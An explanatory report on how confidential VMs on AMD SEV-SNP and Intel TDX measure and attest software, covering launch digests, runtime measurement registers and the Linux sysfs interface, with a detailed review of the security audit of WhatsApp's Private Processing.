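# Runtime measurement of code loaded after boot in confidential virtual machines

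## What does a confidential VM's launch digest cover, and what does it leave out?

A confidential virtual machine (VM) is one whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from the computer running the VM. In an ordinary cloud VM, the provider's control software, called the hypervisor, can read all of the memory. According to AMD, each VM in its design can have its own encryption key, and a hypervisor that tries to read the VM's memory gets only encrypted bytes. AMD's current version of the technology is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) dates them to 2020 and 2021 and describes a shift from protecting single processes, as Intel's older SGX does, to protecting a whole operating system with its unmodified applications.

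The host is the provider's machine and its hypervisor, and the guest is the software inside the confidential VM. Customers who rent a confidential VM assume that the host may be hostile or compromised, and they rely on the processor alone. Even in theory, this protection is limited, because the host can always switch the VM off. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) sets aside denial-of-service and side-channel attacks, as much work in this field does. It also points out that the usual threat model assumes the guest and whoever configures it can be trusted. Encryption does not test that assumption, since it shields a tampered guest from the host just as well as an unmodified one.

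The host starts the guest, copies the first software into its memory, attaches its disks and carries its network traffic, so a customer about to send medical records or a secret key to the VM needs proof of what is inside it. That proof rests on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-384, which both AMD and Intel use here, produces a 48-byte digest. The same input always yields the same digest, changing a single bit yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen digest. A digest therefore identifies one exact sequence of bytes.

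### From challenge to decision

Remote attestation is the procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for the subject, distinguish the attester (here the confidential VM), the verifier that checks the evidence, and the relying party that acts on the result. One of their use cases is the owner of a machine-learning model who releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed. For a confidential VM, a typical exchange runs like this:

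1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, a nonce, and sends it to the guest.
2. The guest generates a key pair, hashes the nonce together with the public key, and asks the processor for a hardware report that includes this hash.
3. The processor's security firmware adds the launch digest (a hash of the VM's initial memory) and other fields from its own records, then signs the result.
4. The guest sends the verifier the report, its public key, and the certificates that link the signing key to AMD or Intel.
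5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the launch digest with a reference value, meaning a digest it has decided in advance to accept.
6. If everything matches, the relying party encrypts the secret to the guest's public key and sends it.

The host carries most of these messages, so the design has to prevent it from tampering with them. On SEV-SNP, the guest encrypts its request to AMD's secure processor with a key that only the two of them hold. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) also specifies sequence numbers for the messages, and the firmware rejects any that arrive out of order. The firmware signs the report with a key unique to the chip and its firmware version, or with one that AMD has issued to the cloud provider.

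Intel's process has an extra step. The guest calls the TDX module, Intel's layer of trusted software between host and guest, which returns a structure that only the same machine can authenticate. A separate quoting enclave, a small protected program, checks that structure and signs its contents with a key that an outsider can verify, producing the quote. Intel also specifies a newer variant that uses a dedicated confidential VM instead of the enclave. Below, "hardware report" means either an SNP report or a TDX quote.

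Step 2 depends on the report data field, which the guest can fill with any value. On SEV-SNP the field holds 512 bits, which the firmware copies into the report without interpreting them. The nonce shows that the processor signed the report after the verifier asked, so the report can't be an old one. The public key ties the report to a particular connection. Without the key, a verifier would learn only that a VM with the right digest exists somewhere, not that it is connected to that VM. When the host requests a report about a guest, AMD's firmware fills the field with zeroes, so the host cannot use such a request to attach its own key to the guest's identity. A guest can also put other data in the field, such as the hash of a log. The signature then proves that the guest supplied the value, but the value is only as trustworthy as the software that computed it.

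A verifier also needs to check the SEV-SNP guest's policy, which is included in the attestation report. One bit of the policy permits debugging, and debugging commands let the host decrypt guest memory. A verifier that overlooked this bit could accept a VM that booted the right firmware but whose memory the host can read.

If the firmware is open source and its build is reproducible, the verifier can build it and compute the reference digest. Google publishes signed endorsements for its own virtual firmware, and a customer who uses them is trusting Google's signature. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that when the measured program is secret, the verifier can confirm that a program with a given digest is running but learns nothing about how it behaves. Even when the code is public, a matching digest only identifies it, and someone has to read the code to judge whether it is any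 good.

### How the processor forms the launch digest

The launch digest appears as the MEASUREMENT field in an SNP report and as MRTD in a TDX quote. On SEV-SNP the hypervisor builds the guest with three commands. One opens the launch and sets the digest to zero. A second inserts memory pages, and the hypervisor repeats it until the initial memory is complete. A third closes the launch and fixes the value. For every 4-kilobyte page the secure processor computes

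`LD_new = SHA-384(LD_old || SHA-384(page contents) || page details)`

where `||` means joining end to end, and the page details include the page's type, its access permissions and its address in the guest. The host could not slip in an extra page, move one or swap two around without changing the result. Once the guest is running, the firmware no longer accepts the page-inserting command, and the digest stays as it is for the life of the VM.

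The digest records some pages without their contents. For pages of the type AMD calls "unmeasured", AMD's firmware records the type and address and puts zeroes where the content hash would go. The firmware does the same for the page of secret keys it generates for the guest and, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, for the page that lists the processor's features. On Google's machines, the digest fully covers the virtual firmware (the VM's equivalent of a PC's BIOS) and the starting register state of each virtual processor. The same firmware therefore gives different digests on a four-processor and an eight-processor VM, so a verifier needs a reference value for each size.

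On TDX, the TDX module hashes the virtual firmware while the host is building the VM, then stores the result in the MRTD register, which is also fixed from then on. A TDX quote includes four runtime registers, the RTMRs, which the guest can add to later. An SNP report has no equivalent registers.

### Firmware only, or the kernel as well

Firmware is a small part of what runs. It starts a boot loader or a kernel, the core of the operating system, and in a plain setup the launch digest covers neither. *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, a set of slides from the 2021 KVM Forum developers' conference, explains that the host can pass a kernel directly to the guest's firmware, which reads it after the VM has started. The secure processor doesn't hash this kernel because it wasn't in the initial memory. The customer would therefore see the same correct digest whichever kernel the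 host supplied.

Measured direct boot extends the launch digest to cover the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small file system the kernel uses while starting up), and the kernel command line, which sets the kernel's options. Before launch, QEMU, the open-source program that creates the VM on the host, hashes all three and writes the hashes into a table in the guest's initial memory. The secure processor measures this table along with the firmware. Later, the firmware reads in the actual files and checks each one against the table. Because the secure processor is slow at hashing, this design has it measure one extra page instead of a whole kernel.

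In QEMU's *i386/sev*, the code change that brought the method to SEV-SNP, QEMU zeroes the page that holds the table before filling it in, because SNP measures whole pages and a stray byte would alter the digest. QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* documents that, under the older SEV scheme, the firmware must not depend on settings kept in its non-volatile store, because the measurement leaves that store out.

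Thijsman and colleagues sort attestation into four levels: the hardware, the firmware, the guest kernel, and the rest of the software. They find that deployed attestation, in its most basic form, concentrates on the hardware and firmware. The hardware report on Google's SEV-SNP machines fits that description. The hashes of the boot loader and kernel are in a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software version of a security chip, which Google's hypervisor manages. On Google's TDX machines, those hashes go into RTMRs, so MRTD covers only firmware.

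### Adding to a record that nobody can shorten

Anything that loads after launch needs a different kind of register, one that a running system can update and yet cannot rewrite. RTMRs and the registers of a TPM both work by a single operation, extend:

`R_new = H(R_old || d)`

Here `R_old` is the register's present value, `d` is the digest of the new item and `H` is the hash function. Suppose a register starts at zero and a guest records a service, a container and a model, with digests d1, d2 and d3. The register then holds

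`R3 = H(H(H(0 || d1) || d2) || d3)`

Now suppose that someone who controls the guest wants to remove the container from the record. The register would have to hold `H(H(0 || d1) || d3)`, but the only way to change it is to extend it again. They would need to find some `x` for which `H(R3 || x)` equals that value, and the best known method for SHA-384 is guessing, which would take about 2^384 tries. Recording the model before the container would also give a different value. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* notes that a final value is awkward to write a policy around, because a minor update or a change of sequence alters the register.

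The arithmetic protects existing entries but doesn't ensure that every item gets one. Something has to hash each item and extend the register before the item starts, because a running program with enough privilege could interfere with its own entry. Birkholz and colleagues describe the correct order as a cascade in which each stage measures the next before handing over control: the firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the kernel, and the kernel could go on to measure applications. If a stage skips its measurement, there is no record of what it skipped.

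### Measuring and enforcing

Measurement records a hash, while enforcement blocks anything that does not match an approved value. Extending a register with a malicious program's digest records the program accurately but does not stop it from running. Protection comes later and from outside the VM, when a verifier reads the evidence and a relying party withholds the key. If the relying party has already sent the key, the entry is useful mainly for an investigation.

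SEV-SNP has its own enforcement feature, the identity block, which is a small structure signed by the guest's owner that contains the launch digest the owner expects. If the host supplies this block at the end of the launch, the firmware compares the expected digest with the one it has computed and completes the launch only if they match. The host can omit the block, but the owner can tell from the hardware report, which carries the digest of the key that signed the block.

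Measured direct boot uses both measurement and enforcement. The secure processor measures a table of hashes, and the firmware checks the kernel against that table. If the firmware skipped this check, the kernel that ran might not match the table. The verifier can rely on the check only because the launch digest also covers the firmware. Likewise, a remote party can treat any rule enforced inside a guest as evidence only if it has evidence of the code that enforces it.

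### One machine, item by item

In this example, a company rents a confidential VM to summarise documents for its clients. The VM boots Linux and starts a Python service from its disk. The service pulls a container from a public registry to convert the documents into text, then downloads a language model from a storage service. The table applies to a VM that uses SEV-SNP and an ordinary writable disk.

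| Item | When it is loaded | Who supplies it | In a firmware-only launch digest? | With measured direct boot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Before the VM runs | Cloud provider | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel, initial RAM disk, command line | During boot | Builder of the VM image | No | Yes, through the table of hashes |
| System services and settings | Late in boot, or at any time after | Image builder and administrators | No | No |
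| Python interpreter and service script | After boot, from disk | The company | No | No |
| Container | When the service pulls it | The container's publisher, through a registry | No | No |
| Model file | When the service downloads it | The model's developer, through a storage service | No | No |

The company's clients care most about the bottom half of the table, where neither column has a yes. Some of those entries could change with a different build. If the company packed the Python service into the initial RAM disk, measured direct boot would cover it. If the disk were a read-only dm-verity volume, Linux would check every block against a tree of hashes, and the company could put the root of that tree on the kernel command line so that the launch digest covered the whole disk. Neither change would cover the container and the model, which arrive over the network, unless a component that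 is already measured checks them on arrival. In one existing method, the host supplies the digest of a container policy at launch, in a separate field of the hardware report.

The row for services and settings covers changes that are easy to underrate and do not affect the launch digest. Galanou and colleagues list firewall rules, kernel hardening and mandatory access controls among the settings that a guest typically applies after boot, along with later changes by configuration tools such as cloud-init. In a cluster run by Kubernetes, the common system for managing containers, an administrator's automation can also add an extra container beside the one the customer requested.

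A guest can request a new hardware report at any time, but the launch digest in it will be the same. A new nonce proves that the signature is recent, though Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be much older. Suppose the summarising VM has been up for ninety days, and in that time an administrator has edited the Python script, the registry has served a newer container and somebody has replaced the model. The report it produces today carries the same launch digest as the one from its first minute, so the verifier still doesn't know what the VM has loaded since launch.

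## What did the audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing find outside the measurement?

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can read them. But summarising unread messages often requires a language model too large for a phone, and most AI services run such models on servers with access to the text. In April 2025 Meta, WhatsApp's owner, announced Private Processing, which summarises messages in confidential VMs designed so that Meta cannot read their contents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that Meta is now bringing the system to its glasses.

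The VMs run on AMD SEV-SNP processors. Those that hold a language model also use NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode, which encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU. An orchestrator VM takes the phone's request and passes it to a predictor VM that runs the model. An outside company, Fastly, relays requests so that Meta can't pick out one user's traffic by its network address. Another, Cloudflare, logs the digests of Meta's released software and signs a proof for each entry.

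The phone, as the verifier, has no fixed reference value for the orchestrator's launch digest and accepts any digest for which Cloudflare has signed a proof. The intended safeguard is that researchers can obtain the matching image and would eventually notice a malicious one. This works only if the digest covers everything that affects what the VM does.

### The review

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to deployed machines, and they ran the VMs under modified hypervisors and with altered disks. They assumed the attacker was a Meta insider with physical access to the hosts, but they did not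 attempt physical tampering.

The auditors made 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. They later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes, without reviewing the whole system again. By the final report of 26 August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 findings, partly resolved four and left eight open. It had resolved six of the high-severity findings and partly resolved the other two. Trail of Bits discussed the results publicly in April 2026 in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (confidential VMs are one type of trusted execution environment, or TEE).

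Meta commissioned a second assessment, of the message summarisation service. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) puts the effort at 115 person-days, and heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings.

### Settings from an unmeasured disk

When one of these VMs started, the host attached a virtual disk holding configuration files, certificates and Cloudflare's proofs, and the guest copied a set of files from it. One file set environment variables, the named settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts. Some environment variables make Linux load extra code into the program, so anyone who could alter the disk could have run their own code inside the VM with full privileges.

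Neither the launch digest nor any other measurement covered that disk. A phone would have received a genuine hardware report with an approved digest and then sent its messages to a VM running an attacker's code. Hess and colleagues rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-13, as high severity and medium difficulty. An attacker needed access to the host or the disk image, and the system was meant to withstand attackers with that access.

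The guest now accepts only a fixed set of variables. It rejects any value that is longer than 50 characters or contains anything other than letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. The auditors confirmed that the finding was resolved.

The disk is still outside the measurement after the repair. The host can still choose among the permitted values, and the phone can't detect which ones it chose. Safety now depends on the code that reads the file, which the launch digest covers, rejecting everything dangerous. Trail of Bits later generalized this into a rule that data loaded by a confidential VM must either be part of the measured boot or be treated as hostile.

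### Hardware descriptions from the host

An operating system reads ACPI tables to identify its hardware. On a physical computer these tables come with the firmware, but in a VM the host's software supplies them. The tables can also include small programs that the kernel runs while setting up the hardware, and those programs can read and write memory.

QEMU passed the tables to the guest through a virtual device during boot. They weren't in the initial memory, so a launch digest that covered the firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk and command line would stay the same whatever the tables contained. The auditors confirmed on a test VM that a table of their own could write to the guest's memory. They reported this as TOB-WAPI-17, also of high severity and medium difficulty.

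AMD advised bringing the tables into the measured boot with a vTPM running in a privileged layer of the guest. Meta instead changed the boot firmware, adopting a version of Stage0 from Google's Project Oak. The launch digest now includes the expected digest of the ACPI tables, and the firmware checks the tables QEMU supplies against that expected digest. The check fails if the host alters a table, and the launch digest changes if the host alters the expected digest. The auditors marked the finding resolved. They also recommended that Meta publish the tables and the QEMU command that generates them, since a researcher who has only the digest can't tell what a table does.

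The same virtual device was part of a medium-severity finding that the host could feed data to the guest through input and output ports. Meta's kernel now allows only listed ports, and the auditors accepted that fix too.

### Models that could contain programs

Meta did record the digests of the model files in Cloudflare's log. The problem described in TOB-WAPI-15 was that the service loaded its models from pickle files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A digest in the log would identify such a file exactly, but only reviewers bound by a confidentiality agreement could open the file, and Hess and colleagues noted that hidden code is harder to find in a model than in source code.

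The auditors classed this finding as informational, with high difficulty. Meta moved to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and the auditors marked the finding resolved after confirming that the old loading calls no longer ran in production. Meta now uses the safetensors format, which stores the model's weights without executable instructions.

Two low-severity findings about the same files are more relevant to measurement. In the first, TOB-WAPI-23, the guest checked each model and prompt against the log, but the main service did not depend on the result. When the auditors altered a file, the checking service reported an error and stopped, but the main service still started. Meta made the main service depend on the check, and testing showed that it no longer starts when the check fails.

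In the second, TOB-WAPI-19, the digest omitted the names of the files. Meta hashed each file in a package separately and then hashed the results in alphabetical order of filename, so that a package of two files had the digest

`D = SHA-256(SHA-256(file 1) || SHA-256(file 2))`

An insider could rename the files without changing `D`, as long as their order stayed the same. The guest might then use the prompt for long conversations on short ones, or use a file as a model even though reviewers had ignored it. The auditors suggested hashing an archive that preserves the names. Meta left the issue unresolved, answering that private files cannot introduce code and that internal controls limit the risk. Ruling out new code deals with the worst case, but a swapped prompt could still change what the model does with somebody's messages.

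### An image that outsiders could not rebuild

The launch digest covered all the code at issue in TOB-WAPI-18, but nothing reliably connected the digest to source code that someone could read. An engineer compiled the boot firmware by hand, and the deployment system fetched it from internal storage. The rest of the image combined public Linux packages with Meta's own compiled programs, and nobody outside Meta could rebuild it to check whether the bytes matched.

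The auditors applied a standard of "eventual transparency", which allowed malicious code to be present for a while as long as someone was likely to find it. They thought the original arrangement failed this standard because a single engineer could have changed one compiled file in a way that Meta's own security staff would probably never discover. Their example was firmware that had a weakened check of the kernel's hash but behaved normally in every ordinary test. Cloudflare would log the firmware's digest, and phones would accept it.

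This was also a high-severity finding, and the auditors called it only partly resolved. Meta now builds its binaries from version-controlled source or lists their checksums in version-controlled manifests, and its automated builds record where each binary came from. These measures help Meta monitor its own engineers, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the complete image in August 2025, and Trail of Bits described full reproducibility as a remaining challenge the following April. Researchers can reverse-engineer the binaries, but this is slower and less certain than reading source code.

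### How software gets in after launch

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated to version 3 on 20 October 2026, sets out a design in which the application is separate from the base image. The base image contains Linux, a package loader and an attestation agent, the program that assembles evidence for the phone. The application arrives as a container, a package holding a program and the files it needs. The components load in stages:

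| Component | What checks it | Evidence for the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk, command line | AMD's secure processor and the boot firmware | Launch digest |
| Root file system, including the loader and agent | The initial RAM disk, using a hash stored inside it | Covered indirectly by the launch digest |
| GPU firmware and configuration | The guest, using NVIDIA's reference measurements | Covered indirectly: the measured guest shuts down if the check fails |
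| Containers, models and prompts | Software in the root file system, using expected digests and Cloudflare's proofs | Proofs sent with the hardware report |
| Revocation list, refreshed while the VM runs | The guest service that receives it | Signed list sent with the hardware report |

The audit also found that in February 2025 the guest switched the GPU into confidential mode without verifying that it was a genuine NVIDIA device (the GPU row). This was a high-severity finding, and Meta has resolved it.

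For each package, the host puts the software, a manifest and Cloudflare's proof into a folder that it shares with the guest. The loader copies the package into the VM, hashes it, and compares the hash with the manifest and the proof before starting anything. It copies the package first because the host could still alter a file in the shared folder after the check.

A container loads once, while the VM is booting, and Meta has to reset the VM to change it. This prevents most of the drift that a long-running VM would accumulate. The launch digest is still not sufficient, because different versions of a container can run on the same base image.

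SEV-SNP has no runtime registers to extend, so the evidence about containers is reported separately. The attestation agent collects the proofs into a bundle and puts hashes of the bundle and of the agent's public key into the report data field. The phone can trust those hashes because the launch digest covers the initial RAM disk, which checks the root file system, which contains the agent.

### What the phone can check

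The phone supplies a nonce for every new connection and checks that the evidence contains it. At the time of the audit there was no nonce, so someone who had compromised a VM once could have kept presenting its old report. The phone also verifies AMD's signature and firmware version, the match between the report and the connection's key, and the proofs for the base image and each additional item that its policy requires.

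Each kind of item has its own namespace in the log, with separate namespaces for the orchestrator's base image, its container and its prompts. The phone now rejects a proof from the wrong namespace. Before the audit it did not check the namespace, so it could have accepted an image that Meta had entered only in an unmonitored test log. Hess and colleagues rated the missing check high severity as well and confirmed the fix, but they still recommended a way for the phone to specify exactly which type of VM it requires.

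Proofs for a base image expire after weeks, and those for a model after months. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn items every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for a day. The guest uses a clock that is set at boot from an authenticated time server and that the host cannot influence.

The phone can therefore confirm that Meta has logged the container and that the container has neither expired nor been withdrawn. The phone directly checks only the orchestrator, which applies its own policy to check the predictor and the other VMs behind it. Users can export the evidence for every VM that handled the data by turning on transparency reports, which are off by default.

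### What users still have to trust

First, the measurement does not show whether the software stays intact after it starts. Hess and colleagues reviewed a proposal for the container design, not the finished code, and warned that a malicious container that broke out into the surrounding VM could produce reports with false container measurements. The hardware report would be genuine, but software in the VM would have put false values in its data field. Meta restricts the containers with Linux's isolation features, which make a breakout harder but provide no evidence that one hasn't happened.

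Users also depend on Cloudflare. Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets outsiders check that nobody has removed or rewritten an old entry. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that Private Processing's log doesn't have one. The auditors had pointed out that Cloudflare and Meta together could show different histories to different people. They treated this as informational because collusion between the companies was outside their scope. Meta left the issue unresolved but promised cryptographic verification in a later version.

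Meta releases the logged binaries to eligible researchers. When an image contains security fixes under embargo, Meta may delay the release by what it says is typically up to 90 days. During that time, phones can accept an image that no outside researcher has seen. Meta keeps models and system prompts private. It says the private items include no code, but one namespace is for a "runtime kernel cache" used by the language model, and such caches usually hold compiled GPU routines. The white paper's list of item types doesn't make clear whether researchers can inspect this cache.

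Private Processing also depends on its hardware. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some AMD chips, and the phone originally couldn't distinguish a report signed with one of those keys from a report made in Meta's data centre. Meta now logs the identities of the machines it has authorised. The auditors called this a partial fix, because outsiders can see the list but can't verify the condition of the chips on it.

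Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that such hardware has not reconciled AI with private messaging. Even a perfect measurement would not settle the matter, as one optional feature shows. If the model determines that a question needs current information, it writes a web search based on the user's prompt and the conversation, and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and limits the model to five queries of 100 characters for each prompt. How much of a private conversation ends up in those queries depends on the model and its instructions, which the public can identify by digest but cannot read. Users can turn the feature off, and can see each query in the app once the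 answer has arrived.

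## How do TDX runtime measurement registers record what is loaded later?

An SEV-SNP hardware report has no register for software loaded after launch, so Meta put the evidence about its containers in the report data field. Intel TDX has four such registers, called runtime measurement registers (RTMRs).

In Intel's TDX specification (2025), each RTMR holds one 48-byte SHA-384 value. The TDX module keeps all four registers in a control structure that neither the host nor the guest can access directly. The registers start at zero, and the guest extends one by calling TDG.MR.RTMR.EXTEND with a register number from 0 to 3 and a 48-byte digest.

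### From a file to a signed quote

Suppose the company that summarises documents moves its VM to a TDX machine, and its clients want to know which language model the service has loaded. One way to record the model runs like this:

1. A loader program in the guest copies the model into the VM's own memory and computes its SHA-384 digest, `d`.
2. The loader gives `d` to the kernel and asks it to extend RTMR[3].
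3. The kernel puts `d` in a buffer and calls the TDX module with the buffer's physical address and the number of the register.
4. The TDX module replaces RTMR[3] with `SHA384(RTMR[3] || d)` and returns a status code.
5. If the call succeeded, the loader passes the model to the program that runs it.
6. A client sends a nonce, and the guest asks the TDX module for a report.
7. The TDX module collects MRTD, the four RTMRs and other fields in a structure called a TDREPORT. The processor adds a message authentication code, a check value computed with a key that only the processor can use.
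8. The host carries the TDREPORT to the quoting enclave, which has the processor check the code and then signs the contents as a quote.
9. The client checks the quote and compares RTMR[3] with the value it expects.

The TDX module receives only the model's 48-byte digest in step 3. Intel's hardware protects the digest from that point on, but ordinary guest software does the hashing in step 1.

The authentication code covers the RTMRs indirectly, through a hash of the part of the TDREPORT that contains them, so the host can't alter a register value on the way to the enclave without the check failing. The check can also fail without tampering, because the processor's key changes if the VM moves to another machine between steps 7 and 8 or the provider updates the processor's microcode. Intel recommends requesting a new report in that case, several times if necessary.

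A guest can request quotes at different stages. In *Secure Bootloader for Confidential Computing*, Yao and Lu of Intel describe fetching one key during boot to decrypt the VM's disk, and another once the operating system is running, for example to decrypt an AI model. The quote for the second key would reflect everything the guest had added to the RTMRs since the first quote, so the model's owner could withhold the key if the guest had recorded something unexpected.

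### Which register holds what

The hardware treats the four registers alike, and their uses are a matter of convention. Much of that convention comes from the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs), which boot loaders already used to record their work before TDX existed. Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib header file* (2025) reproduces a mapping, taken from the UEFI standard for PC firmware, that assigns each of the first sixteen PCRs to a TDX register. The table shows this mapping beside the register contents that Google Cloud lists for its TDX machines.

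| TDX register | Contents on Google's machines | PCRs mapped to it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | 0 |
| RTMR[0] | Firmware configuration: the host's description of the VM, ACPI tables, Secure Boot settings | 1 and 7 |
| RTMR[1] | Boot loader (shim and GRUB) | 2 to 6 |
| RTMR[2] | Kernel and its command line | 8 to 15 |
| RTMR[3] | Whatever the user chooses to record | None |

The ACPI tables in the second row are supplied by the host, and the auditors of WhatsApp's system found that its launch digest did not cover this kind of data. On Google's TDX machines, a host that altered a table would change RTMR[0], but the verifier would still need a reference value for the tables to recognise that the change was bad.

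The mapping pairs registers by purpose, but paired registers can have different contents. PCR 0 on Google's virtual TPM leaves out the full firmware binary so that routine firmware changes don't break verification, whereas MRTD covers the firmware itself. The numbering can also confuse people writing verifiers. In the firmware's event log, MRTD has index 0 and RTMR[0] has index 1, so an entry marked 3 belongs to RTMR[2].

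Other firmware can divide measurements among the registers differently. Yao and Lu's diagram of TD-Shim, a lightweight firmware that starts a kernel directly, shows measurements only in MRTD, RTMR[0] and RTMR[1]. A verifier must therefore identify the firmware from MRTD before it can interpret the other registers.

### What is lost when PCRs share a register

Google's list of PCR contents shows what the mapping combines. PCR 1 records the platform's configuration, including the boot order, and PCR 7 records the Secure Boot policy, which determines whose signatures the firmware accepts on boot software. Call the two digests `p` and `s`, and suppose the firmware records each of them once. A TPM would hold

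`PCR1 = H(0 || p)` and `PCR7 = H(0 || s)`

but on TDX both go into one register:

`RTMR[0] = H(H(0 || p) || s)`

PCR 7 keeps its value when the boot order changes. Two different disk images signed with the same keys can also share a PCR 7 value, so a verifier can use that value to check the signing policy across many machines. RTMR[0] changes whenever the boot order or the signing policy changes. A verifier that has only this register can't tell which of the two changed, or check the policy separately from the boot order.

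Combining measurements in one register also increases the number of reference values a verifier needs. With three acceptable platform configurations and four acceptable policies, a verifier needs seven values if the measurements are in separate PCRs. It needs twelve for the combined register, or 24 if the firmware might record the two items in either order. An event log restores the separate entries if the guest supplies one and the verifier checks it against the register.

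The mapping assigns PCRs 8, 9 and 10 to RTMR[2], although they change at very different rates. PCRs 8 and 9 cover the boot loader's commands and the files it reads, and they stop changing once the kernel starts. Linux uses PCR 10 for IMA, which hashes files as they are executed or read, so PCR 10 can keep changing for as long as the VM runs. If a guest recorded all of these measurements in RTMR[2], it would have no stable value for its kernel.

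Merging also affects keys that a guest creates for itself. On TDX modules that support sealing, the guest can request an encryption key derived from measurements it selects, including particular RTMRs. If it ties a key to RTMR[0] because of the Secure Boot policy, it cannot derive the same key after the boot order changes. This dependence can be useful with RTMR[3]. A service could derive a key tied to that register and then extend the register, so that any program that starts later in the same VM cannot derive the key.

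An optional Intel feature makes frequent updates easier to handle. A guest can present a structure, signed by a software vendor, that lists a product number, a security version and the measurement registers it applies to. The report then includes the signer and the version, so a verifier can set a minimum version without keeping a digest for every release. TDX currently supports only one layer of software described this way, although the specification allows several in principle.

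### The Linux interface

Firmware and boot loaders could use the first three registers during boot, but Linux at first gave ordinary programs no way to extend the fourth, RTMR[3]. When Ortiz (2024) proposed one in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/4] tsm*, a developer who wanted to measure workloads replied that the register was otherwise "completely unused".

The main disagreement was over the log. Bottomley (2024) argued that without one, a "combinatoric explosion" of events could have led to a register's value. The developer who wanted RTMR[3] answered that a TPM has the same limitation and that the feature shouldn't be delayed for months to solve it. A later draft, *[PATCH RFC 0/3] tsm* (Xing, 2024), included a log kept by the kernel. Linux 6.16 adopted a version without the log in 2025, so programs that extend an RTMR have to keep their own record of what they added.

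The version that the kernel's developers accepted, *virt* (Xing, 2025), presents the registers as files in sysfs, a directory tree through which Linux shows the state of devices. They are in `/sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/`:

| File | What it holds | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `rtmr0:sha384` to `rtmr3:sha384` | The four RTMRs | Read, or write to extend |
| `mrtd:sha384` | The launch digest | Read |
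| `mrconfigid`, `mrowner`, `mrownerconfig` | Identifiers that the host set at launch | Read |

Reading an RTMR file returns the register's current value. When a program writes to the file, the kernel passes the bytes to the TDX module as a digest to add to the register, not as a replacement for its value. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), each write must be exactly 48 bytes long and start at the beginning of the file, and the kernel rejects any other write as invalid. A program therefore has to hash the file being recorded first and write the raw digest, because the usual printed form, 96 hexadecimal characters, is too long.

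By default any program in the guest can read the files, but only the administrator account can write to them. The kernel keeps a copy of the register values and fetches a new report from the TDX module when a program reads an RTMR after a write. These readings are useful inside the guest, but they are unsigned, so a remote verifier still needs the quote.

The driver uses one lock for extending a register and taking a report, so only one of these operations can run at a time. A report therefore holds the register's value from either before or after an extension. The lock also protects a memory buffer that both operations use. It doesn't cover any log that a program keeps, so if a program extends RTMR[3] and then writes a log entry, a report taken between the two steps will reflect an extension that isn't in the log yet.

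The lock also doesn't cover the wait for a signature. In *[PATCH v5 5/5] virt* (Xing, 2025), an earlier version of the same change, the driver takes the TDREPORT and releases the lock before it asks the host for a quote, then waits up to 30 seconds for the quote to arrive. If a program extends an RTMR during that time, the quote will be genuine and recently signed but will not reflect the newest entry.

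The interface is still basic. It provides no event log, and the kernel's documentation lists it under "testing", the category for interfaces that developers may still add to. The shared code behind the files, which Xing (2025) introduced in *tsm-mr*, isn't specific to Intel and allows for a processor that offers the same register under a second hash algorithm. Some guests need an extra step before the files appear. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* tells users of recent Ubuntu images to install an additional package for the TDX guest driver, then reboot or load the driver manually.

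### What an entry proves

If a genuine quote shows a value in RTMR[3] that the verifier can reproduce by extending a list of digests in order, the verifier can conclude that software in the guest extended the register with those digests in that order. No program that ran afterwards could have removed a digest, whatever its privileges. The quote doesn't prove that a digest belongs to anything the VM ran, because the TDX module accepts any 48 bytes.

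If a loader hashes a file on disk and then reopens it to run it, the contents could have changed in between. A loader on TDX can avoid this by copying the file into the VM before hashing it, as Meta's loader does on SEV-SNP. Copying doesn't stop a program with administrator rights from recording the digest of an approved model and then loading a different one.

A loader that records each item before starting it, as in steps 4 and 5, must also check that the recording succeeded, because the TDX module can report that it is busy and leave the register unchanged. If the loader ignored this error, it would start the item without recording it in the register.

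Neither the TDX module nor the sysfs interface detects new programs, so a load is recorded only if some software measures it and extends a register. If RTMR[3] is all zeroes, nothing has extended it since launch, even if the VM has loaded many programs and models. IMA can automatically record many kinds of file, but someone has to configure it and connect it to a register that appears in the quote.

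How far a client can trust an entry in RTMR[3] therefore depends on the earlier registers, which identify the software that booted the VM. If the company put its model loader in the initial RAM disk, RTMR[2] would cover the loader's code. A client who had examined that code could then reasonably trust the loader's entries in RTMR[3], as long as nobody had taken control of the loader or the kernel while they were running. If the loader were on an ordinary writable disk, the entries would still be permanent, but the client could not tell from the registers what program had made them.

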